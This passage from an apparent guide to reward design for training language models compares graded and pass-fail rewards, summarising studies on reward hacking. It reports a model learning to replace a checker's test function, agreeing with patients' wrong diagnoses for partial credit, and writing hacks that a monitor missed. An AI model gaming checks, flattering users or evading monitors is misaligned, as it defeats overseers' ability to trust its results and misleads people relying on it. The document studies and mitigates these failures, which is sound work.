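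A gap between two checkers' scores doesn't always mean the policy is hacking. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems, each with one checker that a program could exploit and one that was secure. The difference between the two scores was meant to measure hacking, but many of the gaps came from programs that had bugs but weren't hacking, and the weaker checker had too few tests to catch those bugs. More tests will fix that problem, but a program that tampers with the checker needs a different fix, so a designer has to read some of the disputed outputs before choosing.

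A variation on this check can be used before training. *SARL* (2026), which rewards language models for the structure of their reasoning, sampled 256 responses to each of 30 competition maths problems from both the starting model and the trained one. It then picked the response with the highest structural reward from pools of different sizes and checked the answer with a separate program. Accuracy rose substantially as the pools grew, so the responses that scored highest were more often right. If accuracy had fallen, optimising the same reward more strongly would probably have led the policy to the same high-scoring wrong answers.

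### Training a pass-fail run for comparison

None of these checks shows whether partial credit was worth using. To find out, the designer needs a second run with a pass-fail reward and the same starting model, prompts and number of updates. The comparison should use the full-satisfaction rate, because a run trained on the share of constraints satisfied will do better on that share. Each reward needs runs with several random seeds.

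Published comparisons of this kind have had mixed results. Li and colleagues found almost no lasting difference on programming problems. When the difference is that small, the simpler pass-fail reward is preferable because it gives the policy one fewer proxy to exploit.

In *ACE-SQL* (2026), partial credit did worse than an all-or-nothing reward. To answer a question about a database, one component chooses the relevant columns and another writes the query. A reward for choosing exactly the right columns improved the first component by 2.7 points, while a graded reward improved it by only 0.8. The graded reward also left the whole system 1.5 points worse than before training, possibly because it favoured reasonable but incomplete selections. A query usually can't work without a column it needs. The first component's score still rose, so a designer who measured only that score would have missed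 the decline in the whole system.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found the reverse for agents that work over many turns. After training with the pass-fail reward, the agent's work supported fewer of the required conditions than the untrained model's in four of five seeds. With the graded reward, it supported more in four of five. The graded runs also had a success rate 5.2 percentage points higher. A reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96 percent of the advantage, so the fine detail of the score seems to have added very little. The benefit seems to have come from having some signal in groups where every attempt failed.

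Comparing the graded run with a pass-fail run is uninformative if the pass-fail run learns almost nothing. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), 1,000 steps with a pass-fail reward raised a video model's success from 66.1 to 72.9 percent on mazes, but only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent on a puzzle about connecting coloured dots. Any graded run that learned something would beat the puzzle result, even one that had settled on near misses. A more useful test is to continue training the model from the graded run with a pass-fail reward for a few hundred steps. If the full-satisfaction rate then climbs well above its earlier level, the graded reward had been holding the policy back.

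### Do graded rewards lead to more hacking?

Pass-fail rewards can also be exploited, and one direct comparison found hardly any difference. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. They deliberately left a loophole in the checker. A program could define its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the checker would use that version. The reward was 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiled.

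Without countermeasures, the model learned to replace the tests in all ten runs. It hadn't been told to cheat, and a correct program would have earned the same reward.

When the reward was the share of tests passed instead of pass-fail, hacking took over slightly later, but the delay was too small to be statistically reliable. By the end of training, the hacking rates were nearly the same, and the runs with the share reward wrote slightly more correct programs. The delay is probably because partly correct programs raise a group's average reward, so the first hacks stand out less. Under a pass-fail reward, a single hack among 16 programs gets an advantage of 3.9 if the others all fail. Under the share reward, its advantage is only about 1.5 if the others average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

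In two runs with the graded reward, responses suddenly grew to the maximum length and stopped solving anything, and one of these runs had no loophole to exploit. Wong and colleagues think the long, broken responses became more common because some partly correct programs received a more negative advantage than they did. With the pass-fail reward, they saw this collapse only when they also penalised outputs that a monitor had flagged. Average response length is therefore also worth tracking.

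They also built a medical task with a form of partial credit. The model earned 1 point for matching a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested. It learned to agree with patients more often, even though the right answer earned twice as many points. The half point was easy to get whenever the patient was wrong, while the full point required medical knowledge.

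Easier problems reduced hacking on the programming task. When the model could already solve about half of the training problems, it learned to replace the tests in 60 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent when it could solve a fifth of them. In the runs where hacking still appeared, it began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

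Penalising or discarding the outputs that a monitor flagged also helped in some versions of the experiment. In others, the policy learned to write hacks that the monitor missed, and a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training. No method eliminated hacking without reducing performance. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers had built in, so the comparison between graded and pass-fail rewards could differ elsewhere. When a designer finds a loophole like this one, the surest remedy is to close it, for example by running the tests in a separate process that the submitted program can't alter.
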